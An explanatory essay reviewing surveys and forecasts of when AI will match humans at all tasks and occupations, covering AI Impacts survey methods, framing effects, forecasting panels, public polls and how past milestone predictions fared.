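AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone whose address they could find from five conferences and a journal, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In 2022 they invited half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, chosen at random, and the rate was 17%.

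AI Impacts collected the most recent survey answers in December 2024 but published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered before any machine had won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, so even the newest survey reflects opinion from an earlier stage of the technology.

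AI Impacts turns the individual answers into one date in three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. One person's answer might be 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. The team fits a smooth curve to the three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. This gives a probability for every year, including those the respondent didn't mention.
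3. For each year, the team averages the probabilities across all respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The table gives these dates for two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines meet the same standard for every occupation.

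| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between the 2016 survey and the one in summer 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. In the next survey, little more than a year later and after the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

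The individual answers behind these averages varied widely. Some respondents expected HLMI within a few years and others said "never", which the team entered in 2023 as 100 million years. A large sample gives an accurate estimate of researchers' average view, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement or make the average correct.

A survey's forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve fitting and the averaging require judgment. Suppose three researchers give an event a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of happening by 2056. The mean is 40%, but the median, the middle answer, is only 20% because it gives less weight to the one researcher who is nearly certain. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, puts the median expert's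 chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, which would put the chance by 2056 somewhat above 20%.

### Older polls

People have been polling AI researchers for forecasts since at least 1972. That year Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. The most popular answer, more than fifty years, turned out to be right.

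*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints Michie's results along with those of a survey at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference. The conference marked fifty years since the meeting that gave AI research its name, and several of the field's founders were in the audience. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 23 expected it by 2056, 50 chose more than fifty years (after 2056), and 50 chose "never". Simulating human intelligence is a stricter test than matching what people can do with it, but the question also left out physical skill, which now looks like the harder part.

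Attendees at a 2009 conference on AGI were more optimistic, though only 21 answered the survey. Their median date for a machine that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize was 2045. They expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2040, but GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, so even these enthusiasts were too cautious about conversation.

Müller and Bostrom carried out their own poll in 2012 and 2013, using their less strict definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions.

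| Group | Replies | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The philosophers' and AGI researchers' medians differed by only eight years, although the philosophers were often critical of big claims about AI and the AGI researchers were committed to building it. The overall median was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose dates centuries away and nobody could choose one before 2012. Seven of the 170 respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%.

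Experts have not always moved their forecasts earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers first surveyed in 2019 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. But a group surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models began to improve very quickly.

### How the wording changes the answer

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined in terms of tasks, should bring full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined in terms of occupations. Yet in every survey researchers have predicted that FAOL will come much later than HLMI, by 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of researchers answering each one.

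This is probably a framing effect, in which the way a question is put changes people's answers. Grace and colleagues don't know exactly what produced it, but the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People who answered about FAOL had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could replace.

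Thinking about particular jobs may bring their difficulties to mind. Somebody who has just pictured a surgeon dealing with unexpected bleeding may be less inclined to think machines will soon do everything. "Every task" might instead suggest a list of things like translating a page or writing a program, which machines are learning one after another. People asked about occupations may also have pictured the last human lawyer retiring, even though the instructions told them to consider only what machines could do.

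The other framing effect comes from the form of the answer. AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the years in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups were describing the same probability curve, so their answers should have agreed. In 2023 the 50% point came after 17 years in the answers given as years, and after 34 in those given as probabilities. Asking for years also produced earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. People may take the dates in a question as a hint about what is reasonable, though AI Impacts didn't test this explanation.

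Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time. If an area has come a third of the way in ten years, it needs another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the forecast for HLMI than to the one for FAOL. But this method assumes that the remaining distance is no harder than the part already covered, which is doubtful for robots.

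Wording affects other people's forecasts as well as experts'. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI would wipe out humanity differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

### From a 50% date to a chance by 2056

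The published dates don't say directly how likely researchers think HLMI or FAOL is by 2056. A simple approximation is to assume that the event has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If *m* is the number of years from 2023 to the 50% date, the chance by year *T* is

*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*T* − 2023)/*m*)

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, 24 years away. If the chance of reaching HLMI is the same each year until it happens, the probability of reaching it by 2056 is 1 − 2^(−33/24), or about 61%. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 50% date was 93 years away, and the same calculation gives about 22%.

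The real curves are averages of thousands of individual ones, so they don't have exactly this shape. But the formula gives 10% dates of about 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, which match the dates Grace and colleagues published, so it is a reasonable guide to the years between.

Starting from other answers changes the result a good deal. For the 2024 survey, the formula counts from 2024 instead of 2023.

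| Answers used | Years to a 50% chance | Approximate chance by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023, all respondents | 24 | 61% |
| HLMI, 2023, respondents who supplied the years | 17 | 74% |
| HLMI, 2023, respondents who supplied the probabilities | 34 | 49% |
| HLMI, 2024 | 18 | 71% |
| FAOL, 2023 | 93 | 22% |
| FAOL, 2024 | 74 | 26% |

HLMI is a stricter standard than the claim that no human activity will be clearly beyond machines. Anyone who gives HLMI a 61% chance by 2056 should give the claim at least the same chance, leaving aside activities in which being human is an advantage in itself. But respondents were told to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. If they did so, and there is a 10% chance of a war or a long halt that prevents HLMI, the minimum falls to about 55%.

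The 22% for FAOL is also a minimum for paid work, and it doesn't depend on science continuing undisturbed. FAOL leaves out activities outside any occupation, such as looking after one's own children, though most have a paid equivalent.

The same researchers might give the claim itself a much higher probability than either minimum, because activities become contested before machines do them better and more cheaply. If that contested stage lasted ten years for the last activities, as it did in chess, the claim would come true ten years before HLMI or FAOL. The relevant figure would then be the chance of reaching HLMI or FAOL by 2066, which is about 71% from the question about tasks and 27% from the question about occupations. Ten years is only an illustration, because nobody knows how long the stage would last for work such as plumbing.

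The wording therefore matters more than this adjustment. The question about occupations helps in judging the claim because it made people think about the hardest cases, and a single hard case can make the claim false. But its average is inconsistent with the answers about tasks, and a date of 2116 is hard to reconcile with researchers' own estimates of how far their areas have come. Both questions deserve some weight, so the surveys leave us with a very wide range.

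### Forecasting panels, models and prediction sites

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a narrower question about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

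If it happens at all, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A straight line between the last two dates gives about 60% by 2056, and multiplying that by the 80% chance that it ever happens gives an overall chance of about 48%. The superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, but with a median date of 2047.

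The figure for the claim could be lower than 48%, because a system could meet the definition and still fail at up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every occupation and at all physical work. In other respects the definition is stricter than the claim, since a machine could fall short of the best tenth of accountants and still match a competent one.

Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The site combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and people can update theirs at any time. Its long-running question about the first general AI includes a physical test in which the system must assemble a model car from a kit. Passing that test would be useful, but it would require far less skill than restoring an antique chair.

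Forecasts from explicit models differ even more than opinions do. Grace and colleagues list five such forecasts. One starts from the amount of computing a brain does and estimates when training a comparable machine will be affordable, which gives a median date of 2052. One based on copying a brain in software gives 2064. Two others give dates after 2100, and one that treats progress as a series of rare insights gives a date after 3000. The date depends almost entirely on the choice of model, even though a calculation looks more objective than a guess.

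In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published AI research or contributed to it when AGI would arrive, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought nobody could build it. But 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of all respondents held that view while also expecting AGI within five years or believing it already existed. The sample is small, and the definition is loose enough to be read generously.

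Researchers' conversations seem to have changed in the same direction. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the academic computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would say AI surely won't be able to do soon. He recalls that at a 2017 meeting his colleagues avoided this kind of speculation altogether. He says some of them now expect AI to surpass us at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

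This is testimony from one well-placed observer, and Conitzer doesn't say how many people he asked. He had also recently attended an event for people worried about very powerful AI. Declining to say "surely not" is also a weak commitment, since a researcher who gave robot plumbers a 10% chance by 2030 wouldn't rule them out but would still expect to need a human plumber. If Conitzer had asked roboticists about physical work, they might easily have named a task.

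### What the public expects

Portfolio reports that members of the public expected slower progress than experts did on 71% of the questions the Forecasting Research Institute had put to both groups. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%. In the spring 2026 round, the median date for a model that could complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

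No large public poll has asked about the claim itself. The closest is probably a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, which asked Americans whether robots and computers would, within fifty years, do much of the work humans were doing at the time. About 65% said they definitely or probably would, yet 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form in fifty years. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but like the researchers, respondents were more confident in automation as a whole than in the automation of any job they knew well.

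Other polls cover AI's expected effects instead of its abilities. In 2023, 75% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Someone could believe this and still think many activities will always be beyond machines.

### Which milestones arrived on time

The AI Impacts surveys also asked about particular tasks, and some of the forecast dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts now, unlike one for 2047. All the forecasts in this table come from researchers who answered in 2016, and each date is when they thought there was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do the task.

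| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots still far slower in early 2026 | At least 4 years too optimistic |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met by about 2023 for widely used languages | About right |
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | Met in 2021 or 2022 | 2 or 3 years too pessimistic |
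| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met by GPT-4 in 2023 | 3 years too pessimistic |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | A few driverless routes, but not the whole job | Likely to prove too optimistic |
| Compose a Top 40 song | About 2028 | A song credited to an apparently AI-generated act led a country download chart in 2025 | Open |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km in a city, on two legs | About 2028 | A robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human record in 2026 | About 2 years too pessimistic |
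| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No machine has openly done it unaided | Open |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Olympiad gold in 2025 and new theorems in 2026 | More than 20 years too pessimistic |

A milestone that misses its 50% date doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecasters thought there was an even chance that it would. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about half of a large set of milestones would be reached by their 50% dates. Nine milestones are too few to test this, especially as some were easier to judge than others. Looking at where the big errors were is more informative.

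The worst error was about mathematics. Researchers expected machines to need until 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students whose problems have known solutions. By then, machines may have been proving new theorems for more than twenty years. The forecasts for essays and simple programs were also too pessimistic, but by less. Those for laundry were too optimistic, and those for truck driving probably will be too, which suggests that the forecasters overestimated progress in handling objects while underestimating it in work with symbols. The running robot is an exception, though a road is much more predictable than a basket of clothes.

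The 2023 survey also got the order of two milestones wrong. Researchers expected machines to produce a Top 40 song and a bestseller before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. They expected the bestselling novel about twenty years before machines could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In 2026 machines solved several open problems, but none has yet written a bestseller unaided. Based on that survey, research mathematics would have looked much more likely than popular fiction to be the last activity beyond machines.

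Some of the 2023 forecasts were for 2028, including one that a machine could fine-tune a language model without help. In 2026 Conitzer gave a commercial AI system one short prompt asking it to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It trained a small, poor one, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several and apparently made some progress. This suggests that the researchers' fine-tuning forecast will also prove too pessimistic, although training a poor model is not quite the task in the survey.

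Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across both surveys, 15 nevertheless had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, and three had earlier ones. Over the same period, the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. So researchers had become less optimistic about many separate tasks but more optimistic about all of them together, which is difficult to explain unless they think about the two kinds of question differently.

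### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check because they leave less room for argument. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a machine a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. A machine won gold in July 2025, so a forecast of 50% would have been more accurate than either group's.

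The institute's panel made a smaller error of the same kind in 2026, when it forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so most of the rise that both groups expected by December had already happened.

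Enthusiasts have erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which coding agents score 85% by the middle of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score was about 75% that summer and about 81% at the end of the year. Progress was fast, as the group predicted, but it was slower than in the scenario even in programming, where machines have improved most.

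All these forecasts looked ahead three years or less. They are good evidence that experts have recently underestimated progress on tests, but we can't use them to predict the size or direction of errors over thirty years. Raising every estimate to correct for the Olympiad surprise would have made the laundry forecast worse.

### Who didn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the people invited to the survey didn't reply, so those who did may be unusual. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that this probably made little difference. The invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about the dangers had no obvious reason to reply more often. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. At least 90% of those who saw each ordinary question answered it, and the question they skipped most often was about when machines would be able to do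 the job of an AI researcher.

AI Impacts could also compare some respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this would make the published date slightly earlier. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, so their lower response rate can't have changed the result much.

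Low response rates are normal for surveys of this kind. AI Impacts mentions a larger recent survey of AI researchers with a rate of only 4%. But comparing participants by sex and education can't rule out that people alike in those respects hold different opinions. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them objected partly to the consequences they expected from such surveys.

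The 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. Those researchers may expect faster progress than others in the field, so having too few of them could skew the results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would cause explosive growth.

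Company researchers are better informed because they can use models that nobody outside has seen. Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If they do, academics will be forecasting from older models. But people who expect very capable machines are more likely to take jobs building them, and many own shares that would be worth more if they were right. Adding company researchers to the survey would probably make the predicted dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

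### Whether expertise in AI helps

Knowledge of AI helped with the Olympiad question. Specialists gave the correct outcome a probability of 8.6%, which was very low but nearly four times the superforecasters' figure. Across all the short-term questions in that tournament, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress on long software tasks than experts did. Their median date for eight-hour tasks at 80% success was 2028, two years before the experts'.

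Research in other fields has found that experts often predict their own subject poorly, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and AI researchers have no training in forecasting. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people, and the rest were mostly giving quick answers. An average of many poor guesses can still be good, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but only if the errors largely cancel out. They don't when a whole profession makes the same mistake, as happened with the forecasts about mathematics.

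To predict when machines will be able to do the activities they still can't, forecasters also need to understand those activities. Predicting when surgery will be automated requires knowing how surgeons work, and few machine-learning researchers do. Surgeons seldom know how quickly robots are improving. It would be better for each group to explain its field to the other before anyone gives a date. Roboticists and electricians could do the same, starting with a morning together on a wiring job in an old house.
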